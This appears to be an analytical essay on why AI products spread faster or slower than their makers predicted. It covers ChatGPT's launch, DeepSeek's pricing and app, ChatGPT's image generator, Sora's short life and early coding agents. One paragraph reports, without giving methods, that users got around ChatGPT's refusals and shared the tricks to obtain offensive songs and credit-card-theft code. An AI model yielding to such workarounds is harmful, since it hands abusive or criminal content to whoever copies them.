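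*OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) puts OpenAI's total revenue for 2024 at $3.7 billion. OpenAI had expected $2.7 billion of that to come from ChatGPT and about $1 billion from other businesses that used its technology. The expected $1 billion alone roughly matched the company's earlier forecast for total revenue. So OpenAI may have predicted its existing business quite well but underestimated its consumer business, which barely existed in December 2022. It only began selling a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription in February 2023.

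Early user counts are stronger evidence than revenue of what a new interface can do by itself, because by 2024 subscribers were paying for GPT-4 and other models far more capable than GPT-3.5. This applies even more to 2025 revenue, which reached $13.07 billion according to audited documents described in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

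### Thirty million users or a hundred million

Korzekwa (2023) traced the figure of a million users in five days and found that it seems to come entirely from a tweet by Altman. Altman had an incentive to promote the product, but there is no particular reason to doubt the number. Later in December, he even asked Brockman to delete a tweet saying that ChatGPT had reached two million users, because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth.

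Estimates for the end of January 2023 differ much more. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the investment bank UBS's estimate of 100 million monthly active users, based on data from the web analytics firm Similarweb. But two people with knowledge of OpenAI's own figures told The New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* gives Similarweb's estimate of daily visits for the same period, which is five times as high.

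The different definitions don't explain the gap in users. If the 30 million were everyone who had ever used ChatGPT, that figure should be larger than the number who used it in January. Timing doesn't seem to explain the gap in visits either. Similarweb estimated that traffic was growing by 3.4% a day, and at that rate it takes about seven weeks to grow fivefold, so the insiders' figure would have had to be from mid-December.

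Some of the difference may come from people who visited the website but never used the chatbot. Similarweb counts visitors even if they left without opening an account, and at the time many people found only a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity. OpenAI could count the accounts that used the chatbot. Similarweb also has to estimate traffic from outside, partly using data from browser extensions, which is why Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers the 30 million much more reliable. He is probably right about the number of people who had used the chatbot, though the 100 million may be closer to the number who wanted to try it.

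News reports often added that ChatGPT had grown faster than any app in history. Korzekwa found that the UBS analysts had said only that they could not recall a faster rise. The game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016, less than half the time ChatGPT took even by the higher estimate. But Pokémon GO had months of press coverage before its release, while Korzekwa found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch. In the Bass model, this means that almost nothing had raised p, the rate of adoption without word of mouth, before launch day.

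People kept using ChatGPT. The Verge reported that it had 300 million weekly active users by December 2024, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. OpenAI kept replacing the model during those years, so the original release can explain at most the first few months of use.

### Dialogue training as the cause

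Some OpenAI researchers thought dialogue training had helped a lot. Fedus told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect, and Leike called the result "amazing progress." So the public may have been responding to a better model after all. The timing can't settle this, because OpenAI released the dialogue-trained model and the free chat page on the same day.

The benchmark results that Schulman mentioned are weaker evidence than they seem. A model could get much better at keeping track of a long conversation or recovering from a misunderstanding without scoring higher on a test made up of separate questions.

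Older models already had many of ChatGPT's abilities, if ability means what a model can do when used well. A skilled user could word a request carefully, see what was wrong with the answer, and paste the exchange into a new request with corrections. Dialogue training made most of that skill unnecessary. Although it changed the model itself, its main effect was similar to that of a good interface, since it let beginners get results that had previously required practice.

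BlenderBot's failure shows that a free chat page is not enough for mass adoption. Its model was weaker, and people soon lost interest. ChatGPT needed the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and probably the dialogue training too. But OpenAI's testers already had a chat interface and a model trained for dialogue, and most of them did not use it every day. They lacked other users. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after the launch. Each screenshot gave other people an idea of what to ask, whereas the testers had been unsure what to ask. In the Bass model, this is a rise in q, the influence of existing users, and a trial with 50 people could hardly have produced it.

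OpenAI could have measured the effect of dialogue training by giving half of the visitors to ChatGPT's free page InstructGPT instead, but there is no sign that it did. I suspect InstructGPT would have attracted fewer users than ChatGPT but still far more than the staff forecast, because many developers were already chatting with models that had no dialogue training.

### The risk assessment before the launch

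OpenAI's staff judged ChatGPT's risks mainly by comparing it with what was already available. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team did not see ChatGPT as "a completely new risk," because people were already using GPT-3.5 and the team considered that model safe enough. The team found that GPT-3.5 produced all the same kinds of unwanted outputs as ChatGPT.

Before the release, OpenAI employees and outside groups tested the chatbot by trying to make it misbehave. The team spent much of its two-week sprint on this because nobody had yet checked the system for security weaknesses. Schulman's biggest concern was that the model made things up. He said it had been somewhat more factual and safer than other models in limited evaluations, and the team considered this enough reason to go ahead.

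If ChatGPT's answers were no worse than GPT-3.5's, a single conversation with it was no more dangerous. But the total harm also depends on how much people use the service, which the comparison left out. Suppose one visit in 100,000 leads to a seriously harmful answer. A service with 50,000 visits a day would produce one such answer every two days. With five million visits a day, the lower of the two estimates for January, it would produce 50 a day.

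Some problems hardly existed until many people had access. GPT-3.5 could already write a passable school essay, but few students had an API account. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, students were using it for homework, and school districts including New York City's banned it. Users also found ways around the chatbot's refusals and posted them online, where anyone could copy them. They used these methods to get songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers.

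Agarwal said that most of these problems were not new to the team, but that ChatGPT's popularity had made them critical. Schulman, however, had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and said that OpenAI might have chosen some of its training data differently had it known. Leike thought a system's real safety problems were very difficult to anticipate before release, so the company put much of its effort into watching how people used ChatGPT, which already had tens of millions of users, and responding to what it found.

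## DeepSeek's price cut and free reasoning app, 2024 to 2025

Like OpenAI with ChatGPT, DeepSeek misjudged the public, but it misjudged its competitors first. In May 2024, the Chinese AI company, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, priced its V2 model so low that much larger companies cut their prices within days. In January 2025, its free phone app reached first place in the US App Store 16 days after its release.

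### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek released V2 on May 6, 2024, and sold access to it through an API. AI companies usually charge for API access by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. V2 cost 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was charging 120 yuan for the same amount of output from its Ernie 4.0 model.

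Two design changes made V2 cheap to run. A language model has to store intermediate results for every token of a conversation, and DeepSeek found a way to shrink the memory this takes to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. It also divided the model into many parts, only a few of which process any one token.

Other Chinese companies responded in this order:

| Date in May 2024 | Company and model | Old price, yuan per million tokens | New price |
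|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Zhipu, GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | first published price | 0.8 |
| 21 | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21, four hours later | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | not reported | free |

iFlytek followed on May 22, according to Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, though its new price still came to 21 yuan per million tokens. The startup 01.AI refused to join in and kept charging 20 yuan.

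DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the reaction very surprising in a July 2024 interview, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said DeepSeek had not expected everyone to be so sensitive to price and had simply set its own by adding a small profit to its costs. In his view, Zhipu's cut hardly counted because it applied only to a basic model. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its best model, and the others then had to follow. Liang had never expected the big companies to sell at a loss, and he knew their costs were much higher than his.

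The profit may have been larger than Liang suggested. KrASIA puts the gross margin at over 70% when the servers are fully busy, although that leaves out idle hours and the cost of research. Liang had priced V2 to pay for itself. According to KrASIA, the big companies could afford to lose money on their models because they used them to attract customers to their other cloud services, where they could hope to earn the money back.

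The cuts applied to APIs, so none of this shows that many more people began to use AI. Liang said attracting users was not DeepSeek's main purpose. He expected other companies to build applications on its models and saw no need for DeepSeek to make its own, although he did not rule it out.

### From V3 to first place

DeepSeek brought out its own app within six months of that interview. It first appeared in the US App Store on January 10, 2025, as Jiang reported in *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store*. Five days later, DeepSeek (2025) announced it officially, promising no advertisements and no in-app purchases. The app came in the middle of a quick series of releases:

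| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | Preview of a reasoning model on DeepSeek's website |
| Late December 2024 | V3, a general-purpose model, and its training cost |
| January 10, 2025 | Free app, running V3 |
| January 20 | R1, a stronger reasoning model, free on the website and in the app |
| January 26 | App reaches first place in the US App Store |
| January 27 | Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fall 17% |

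The app did well, but not remarkably, in its first two weeks. By Thursday, January 23, Americans had downloaded the iPhone version about 99,000 times, according to Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*. That total was about half of what one developer had estimated an app needs in a single day to reach first place, yet three days later DeepSeek was in first place. The app rose even faster in India, from 102nd place on January 25 to first on January 27, according to Das Gupta (2025), *Disruptive China's AI DeepSeek most downloaded app on Apple iOS in India*.

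Worldwide downloads rose from about 1 million on Friday, January 24, to 2.6 million by Monday morning, and more than 80% of all downloads had come in the previous seven days, according to Economy Middle East. The Star's *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India* (2025) puts the total at 16 million in the app's first 18 days, compared with 9 million for ChatGPT's app. The 18 days probably run from the official announcement on January 15, because a count from January 10 would require more than 13 million downloads in about a day after that Monday. The comparison favors DeepSeek, since ChatGPT had been available as a website for months before it had an app.

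### What free users could see and do

A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. The steps may include checking a result or abandoning one method for another. Answers tend to improve as the chain gets longer, especially in mathematics and programming. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024.

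Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, explained how DeepSeek trained its own reasoning model. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a version of V3 questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model made several attempts at each question, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to reward those that had the right answer and set out their steps in the right format. It did not use human rankings, as OpenAI had for ChatGPT. After thousands of rounds, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

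R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed several languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of worked examples written in a readable form. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, added examples of ordinary writing and factual answers, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

The app used V3 unless a person tapped a button labelled "DeepThink (R1)", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek explained*. The app then displayed R1's chain of thought as the model produced it, followed by the answer. People could use R1 as often as they liked for free. OpenAI charged $20 a month for limited access to o1 and $200 a month for unlimited access. Even paying customers saw only a summary of o1's chain of thought, as The Decoder noted.

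R1 therefore offered little that ChatGPT subscribers did not already have, but it was a large improvement for people who had only used the free version.

### The model or the interface

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that people should have noticed V3 rather than R1. He considered V3 the real innovation because it came close to the best American models on some important tasks and cost much less to train. R1 added a second stage of training that several companies could manage at the time, and essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention largely because it showed its chain of thought, which he called "a user interface choice" that had nothing to do with the model itself.

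Sam Altman gave a similar explanation in the March 2025 interview with Stratechery. He thought DeepSeek went viral because it had put a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in a free tier and had shown the model's chain of thought, which he called "sort of transfixing." He praised the model but did not think its capability was the cause. OpenAI had hidden its own models' chains of thought for what he considered good reasons, but he accepted that this had left an opening for someone else.

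Altman and Amodei both ran companies that competed with DeepSeek, so both had a reason to play down its model. Amodei was also arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would have been harder to defend if DeepSeek had made a breakthrough with few chips. Altman's account is more persuasive because he admits in it that OpenAI had made a mistake.

The model and the interface are also harder to separate than Amodei suggests. Any company can choose to display a chain of thought, but most people would have found R1-Zero's hard to read. DeepSeek had to train R1 to write steps that people could follow, so the interface depended partly on the model.

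R1 also performed well in tests. Jiang reported that it ranked third on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, behind two of Google's Gemini models and above OpenAI's o1 series. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched the December version of o1. Thompson considered it competitive with o1 but not in the lead, since OpenAI had already demonstrated a stronger model, o3. DeepSeek gave programmers another reason to be interested by releasing R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a licence that let anyone run or modify it.

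The news covered much more than the app, including the cost of training V3. DeepSeek had reported that the training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the research and failed experiments before the final training run. Many people nevertheless compared it with the billions that American companies spend in total, and such a misleading comparison can attract as many users as an accurate one. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had trained its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that DeepSeek reportedly owned chips worth about $1 billion.

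Thompson gave several reasons for the alarm, including that China had caught up with the leading American laboratories, although many people had assumed it was worse at software, and that DeepSeek had managed this despite restrictions on chip exports. He understood the technology and had written about R1 on January 21, but by his own account he completely failed to foresee the reaction, so the misprediction extended beyond the developer.

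### What the timing can separate

V3 and its training cost had been public for about a month before the jump in downloads, so neither was enough by itself to cause it. The app wasn't enough by itself either, because if more than 80% of its 2.6 million downloads came in the week before January 27, it had only about half a million in its first ten days.

Visible reasoning also failed to produce a jump in adoption when DeepSeek (2024) first offered it, in a November preview that anyone could try on the website. The preview was a limited test, though, because users could send only 50 messages a day, according to Maginative, and there was no phone app. It also ran on a smaller model with a different base, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes. The app's announcement on January 15, five days before R1's release, listed a "Deep-Think mode". If that mode showed the preview's reasoning, even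 visible reasoning in a free app attracted relatively few people until R1 arrived.

DeepSeek first reached the top of the App Store chart on Sunday, January 26, according to Tech Edition's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT as the No. 1 app on the App Store*. Nvidia's shares fell the next day, too late to explain that rise. The fall could still explain many of the later downloads, as the total rose from 2.6 million on Monday to an eventual 16 million, because it introduced DeepSeek to people who never read about AI.

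The causes arrived in the same week, so their timing does not show how much each one mattered. From January 20, people could get a stronger model, unlimited free use of it and a readable chain of thought, while the press was writing about China catching up. The dates also do not show whether news coverage or friends' recommendations brought most people in. In the Bass model, news coverage would raise p and recommendations would raise q, and the 101-place climb in India over two days is compatible with either.

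The evidence best fits the explanation that R1 gave the press a reason to write about DeepSeek, and the free app let readers try the model themselves. Visible reasoning probably made the app more memorable to people who opened it, but how much this added to adoption is unknown.

### OpenAI's free tier after DeepSeek

Altman told Stratechery that DeepSeek had changed his thinking about what to offer for free, and that free users would get GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's description in SemiAnalysis, it combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them for each question. Previously, users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu.

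Before GPT-5, less than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from Altman that Willison (2025) quotes. After the launch, the share rose to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 plan. Altman published these numbers within days of the launch, when some people were presumably trying out the new model. But subscribers had been able to choose reasoning models for months, and most had not done so. Changing the default setting more than tripled the share who used them. A count of weekly users would not show this shift, although it changed which model millions of people were talking to.

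The figures also make it less likely that reasoning drew people to DeepSeek. Its app, too, used the ordinary model, V3, unless people tapped a button to turn on R1. Newcomers may have tapped it more often than ChatGPT's regular users opened a menu, particularly if they had read about R1, but many of those 16 million downloads may have led only to conversations with V3.

OpenAI misjudged its users again with the router. Some complained that it chose models badly, and others wanted their old model back. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o for paying users, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied such systems, told Fortune he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models.

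On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and those on its cheapest plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that a person familiar with the decision told Wired the router was reducing the number of daily users, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs more to provide. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat.

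When a conversation showed signs of psychological distress, the router had also sent it to a better-suited model. Free users lost that safeguard too. OpenAI justified this by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests than its predecessors.

In August 2026, when ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) unlimited free text chats with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button for harder questions. DeepSeek had offered much the same arrangement 19 months earlier, with an ordinary model by default and reasoning for anyone who tapped a button.

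### How much of DeepSeek's use lasted

DeepSeek's downloads fell 72% between the first and second quarters of 2025, to an average of 22.6 million a month, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile in Tech Edition (2025). Its monthly active users in mainland China fell only 9% in the second quarter, to 170 million. By August it had 143 million, and ByteDance's Doubao had overtaken it with 157 million, as Chow reported in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*.

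In May 2026, DeepSeek still had 130 million monthly users in China, about 70% of its average in the first quarter of 2025. But the market had grown, and DeepSeek trailed Doubao, which had 382 million, and Alibaba's Qwen, which had 167 million, according to TechNode (2026). The share of Chinese AI app users who used DeepSeek in a given month fell from roughly six in ten in the spring of 2025 to about one in four a year later.

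These totals do not measure retention among people who joined in January 2025. They also cover only China, so they do not show whether the Americans and Indians who put the app at the top of their charts kept using it.

DeepSeek made little effort to retain users. According to leaked minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting, discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said the company had considered closing its consumer products in 2025 but kept them because their users turned out to be so loyal. He also said DeepSeek deliberately left many existing products unimproved so that its researchers could work on more capable models. ChinaTalk considers much of the rush by Chinese businesses and government offices to install R1 a fad, although some of the businesses became lasting customers.

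DeepSeek's API prices remain very low. Caixin Global (2026) reported that DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4-Pro model permanent in May 2026. The discount brought the price of new input to 3 yuan per million tokens, less than a tenth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5. However, the market had changed since the 2024 price war. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers were raising prices or limiting use because they had more demand than they could easily serve.

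## ChatGPT's image generator and the Sora app

Two months after DeepSeek's app reached first place, OpenAI again underestimated how popular one of its own releases would be. On March 25, 2025, it added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and more than 130 million people used it in the first week. That September, OpenAI launched Sora, a separate app for making and watching short AI videos. This time it predicted a hit. Sora topped the US App Store within a week, but less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

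### A better image generator

ChatGPT could already make pictures using DALL-E, a separate image model. The new generator was part of GPT-4o, which also handled text, so it could use the whole conversation. A user could ask for a picture and then request changes without starting again. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) reported that the model could also put legible text into an image and follow instructions about 10 to 20 separate objects, whereas other systems struggled with five to eight.

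ChatGPT's image generator could also redraw a photo that the user uploaded. Willison (2025) tested this in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* by uploading a selfie and asking the model to add a bear. The result clearly showed Willison, although the model garbled the lettering on the T-shirt and added a second earphone.

ChatGPT's image generation therefore did improve, but OpenAI had already shown impressive examples of the feature when it announced GPT-4o in May 2024. It then took more than ten months to release it. By then, Willison noted, Google's Gemini already offered the feature.

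OpenAI loosened its rules at the same time. It had tried to stop DALL-E from depicting any public figure, but it let the new generator depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It also said it had blocked requests for the style of a living artist, but paying users could imitate Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki cofounded, according to *Sam Altman says ‘10% of the world now uses our systems’* (Nolan, 2025). That style seems to have been the main attraction. Users could upload a family photo and see it as a frame from a Miyazaki film.

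### A million sign-ups in an hour

OpenAI had announced the generator for both paying and free users, but free users had to wait until the following week (Chee, 2025, *OpenAI*). On Monday, March 31, a million people signed up for ChatGPT within an hour (Morris, 2025, *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*). Its first million had taken five days. Altman called the demand "biblical" and asked people to make fewer images because his team needed sleep.

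Free users got the generator that same week, with usage limits, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. The timing suggests that free access helped produce the record hour, although subscribers had already had several days to post their pictures.

OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025), which draws on interviews with OpenAI's engineers, reports that 100 million new users signed up that week. That would require an average of about 600,000 sign-ups an hour, when the peak was one million in an hour. This is possible, but OpenAI's figure of 130 million users is safer, and it presumably includes many people who already had accounts.

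Orosz writes that the load was far higher than OpenAI had expected and prepared for. When the spike began, most of the engineering teams assumed that something was wrong with their metrics, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images*. OpenAI was much better placed to forecast demand than it had been in 2022, since it had hundreds of millions of users and presumably knew how often they asked DALL-E for pictures. But those requests showed only how much people wanted a weaker product, so they were as poor a guide as AOL's 20-hour plan had been. The misjudgment also mattered for safety, because OpenAI had promised to monitor how people used its looser rules on public figures and suddenly had hundreds of millions of images to monitor.

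How many of the newcomers stayed is less clear. Nolan reports that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly active users in December 2024 and 400 million in February 2025. In April, Altman said that about 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems a lot, or around 800 million people. He was probably exaggerating or counting something other than weekly users, because SFELC's *Innovating in the AI Era*, the program for a September talk by ChatGPT's head of engineering, gives a figure of 700 million weekly users.

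Even 700 million is in line with the earlier trend. Over the winter, ChatGPT had been adding 40 to 50 million weekly users a month. At that rate, it would have had 660 to 725 million by September without a new image generator. The surge may mostly have brought in people who would have joined later anyway, or it may have offset a slowdown in other growth.

The better model still mattered, since DALL-E had already been in ChatGPT without causing such a rush. Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati reported that some OpenAI employees had noticed at the time that smarter models no longer increased ChatGPT's use as earlier upgrades had, because most people did not seem to need deeper research or harder calculations. But anyone could see that the pictures had improved, and each one posted online gave other people an idea to try, as screenshots of ChatGPT had in 2022.

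### Sora's launch

OpenAI previewed its first Sora model in February 2024 and began offering AI video that December, more than nine months before it launched the Sora app. Subscribers to ChatGPT's $20 plan could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month at no extra cost, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here*.

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released both a new video model, Sora 2, and a new app for using it. In videos from earlier models, a basketball that missed the hoop might jump into it anyway. Sora 2 could make the ball bounce off the backboard, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), and it produced speech and sound effects. In the app, users could record a short clip of their face and voice and then appear in any scene they described. They could also let friends put them into videos, a feature known as cameos. The videos appeared in a scrolling feed like TikTok's. The app was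 free, but at first it was available only to iPhone owners in the United States and Canada who had an invitation.

OpenAI's launch post said the release might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video," and Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that it felt to many at the company like a ChatGPT moment for creativity. Employees had tried the app for a week, and some told the Sora team they were making new friends at work because of it. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal report by Jin and Toonkel (2026), says that other employees feared a social app would hurt OpenAI's brand or worried about safety.

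The internal trial was also an easy test for a social app, because the testers all worked for the same company and could find colleagues on it. Sora's trial was therefore more likely to overstate demand than to understate it. ChatGPT's 2022 trial probably understated demand, because its testers had no other users to copy.

At first, OpenAI seemed to have been too cautious. Sora reached first place while people still needed an invitation to make videos (Axios, *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things*, 2025). Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, announced a million downloads in under five days, which he said was faster than ChatGPT (Engadget, *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT*, 2025). Within ten days, the app had 2 million weekly active users (TBPN Digest, *Sam Altman and Bill Peebles on Sora's launch*, 2025). Altman admitted that OpenAI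 had expected to slow the growth but failed (The Hans India, *Sam Altman on Sora’s Viral Storm*). In *Sora update #1*, he wrote that each user was also making many more videos than the company had expected.

Ben Thompson was unimpressed by Sora when it came out. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he conceded that he had underestimated the appeal of funny videos with friends in them.

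### How quickly people left

Most people who tried Sora soon gave it up. Only 2% of new users were still using it after seven days and 1% after 30, according to Sensor Tower figures in RCTV's *Sora shutdown*. Monthly downloads peaked at 3.33 million in November and fell to 1.13 million by February. Jin and Toonkel reported that Similarweb's estimate of users worldwide peaked at roughly a million soon after launch and later fell below 500,000. These figures seem to be for daily users, because Dailey gives Similarweb's December figure as 750,000 a day.

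These estimates do not fit together well. About 40,000 people a day downloaded the app in February. If 98% of them left within a week, Sora could hardly have had hundreds of thousands of daily users. Similarweb may have counted people who used Sora's website. Even a generous estimate gave Sora only a little over a million weekly users in early 2026, compared with about 900 million for ChatGPT, according to Fast Company Middle East.

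OpenAI correctly predicted that there would be initial excitement, though it underestimated how much, but it was wrong about what people would do afterwards. A forecast of first-week users would not have revealed this mistake.

### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI announced the closure on March 24, 2026, a week before the app would have been out for six months. Altman had promised at launch to change the service, and if necessary discontinue it, unless most users felt after six months that it had improved their lives. A spokesperson instead cited a narrower focus and growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing its "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, as Axios'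 *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported.

Jin and Toonkel add that OpenAI had almost finished a new model and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic in the market for those products. Sora was also no longer clearly ahead in video generation, and industry sources quoted in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) said it lagged behind competing models.

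OpenAI's decision to discontinue the Sora app seems to have been sudden. Disney had agreed in December to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the public did. The investment never went ahead, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

Sora also caused legal and reputational trouble. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after protests from their families' estates and an actors' union, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). It at first let users include copyrighted characters unless the owners objected, but reversed that policy within days. Monthly downloads did not peak until November, so the first restrictions did not immediately drive newcomers away, though some users may have lost interest once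 they could no longer make whatever they liked.

### The cost of a video

Sora would have been expensive to run even if more users had stayed. It was losing roughly a million dollars a day, according to a person who spoke to Jin and Toonkel. With half a million to a million daily users, that is $1 to $2 per user per day. Someone who used it every day would have cost OpenAI $30 to $60 a month, more than a $20 subscription.

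The Human2AI's *OpenAI shuts down Sora* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, $15 million a day, and puts the cost of a ten-second clip at about $1.30. At that price, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 11 per user at the peak. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, free users could make only about five a day. A million dollars would pay for about 770,000 clips, which is more believable.

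Images are far cheaper than videos. McKay reports in *Developers Can Now Tap OpenAI’s Image Model Through API* that OpenAI charged developers as little as about 2 cents for a low-resolution picture. Even if the $1.30 estimate for a video is several times too high, OpenAI could give away many pictures for the cost of one clip.

Within days of Sora's launch, Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that many people were making funny videos for three friends, and that no advertising could cover the cost. He expected that some users would have to pay for each video. Until they did, every regular user would add to Sora's losses.

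### A new app or an existing one

OpenAI considered putting Sora into ChatGPT. Altman told Stratechery that ChatGPT was too personal and private for this, and that social features might make people wonder whether they should still tell it about their deepest problems. A separate app avoided that risk, but people who tired of making videos had no other reason to open it. Someone who joined ChatGPT for a Ghibli portrait could come back the next day for help with an email.

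People probably grew tired of Ghibli portraits too. If many of the people who joined to make them left, the loss would have been hard to see in ChatGPT's total, because the service already had 400 million weekly users. Sora had no such base, so its losses were obvious. The difference in how long the two surges lasted may therefore be smaller than it looks.

The feed was probably a bigger handicap. People could share a ChatGPT picture in the apps their friends already used, whereas Sora's feed had to compete with established social networks for their time. In early December, users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora and 90 on TikTok, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Dailey. Fast Company Middle East argues that social networks depend on a connection to the real world, which Sora's invented scenes lacked. Altman said that small groups sharing jokes about each other made up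 more of Sora's use than he had expected, and those groups could share their jokes in a messaging app without ever looking at the feed.

Google's image generator, nicknamed Nano Banana, resembles the ChatGPT case more closely. It went viral in August 2025 and was available in Gemini, Google's existing assistant. Google had been gaining rapidly on OpenAI ever since, according to a December 2025 news report reposted by Low (2025). Some of the later gains probably came from Gemini 3, a much stronger general model that Google released in November. Gemini could already generate images before ChatGPT's surge in March, so having the feature first had not been enough to trigger mass adoption.

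Both image generators were part of existing assistants, while Sora offered videos in a new app, so these cases can't show whether the separate app or the video format did more to limit Sora's use. Video inside ChatGPT would have been a better test. Sora's researchers were about to start training a model for this when OpenAI calculated the cost and cancelled it.

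## Coding and computer-use agents, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI closed Sora partly to free up chips for coding products such as its agent Codex. Agents carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and several spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code began as one engineer's way of learning the company's API. An independent programmer who had no model of his own created OpenClaw, one of the most talked-about agents of early 2026.

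### A model in a loop

A chatbot passes a question to a model and shows the user the reply. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. A program sends the model the user's task and a list of tools for actions such as reading a file, running a command or opening a web page. The model replies with a request to use one. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of another request.

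Permissions determine which folders the model can open and which commands the program runs without asking the user. A computer-use agent can also see the screen, click and type, so it can operate software made for people. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI study, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) describe the change as a shift from conversing with a system to delegating work to it.

In a chat window, a model can only explain how to rename 500 files, but with a tool for running commands it can rename them. The model's capability hasn't changed, because a user could have copied each command out of the chat window, run it and pasted back the result. Few people would have had the skill or patience to do that, and the agent does it for them.

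### Claude Code

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and built the first version of Claude Code in a couple of days, as he recalls in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He ran it in a terminal, a window where users type commands, so that he didn't have to design an app. When he asked it what music he was listening to, the model wrote a short program in a language he didn't know to query his music player.

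The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which programmers then used mostly to complete the line of code they were typing. Cherny calls this a "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do much more, but nobody had built a product that used those abilities.

Boris Cherny's first post about Claude Code inside Anthropic got two likes, according to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a summary of an interview. But when he released a version to his colleagues that November, 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and half within five days, according to *The Accidental Revolution*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it, Cherny told Bloomberg for *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026).

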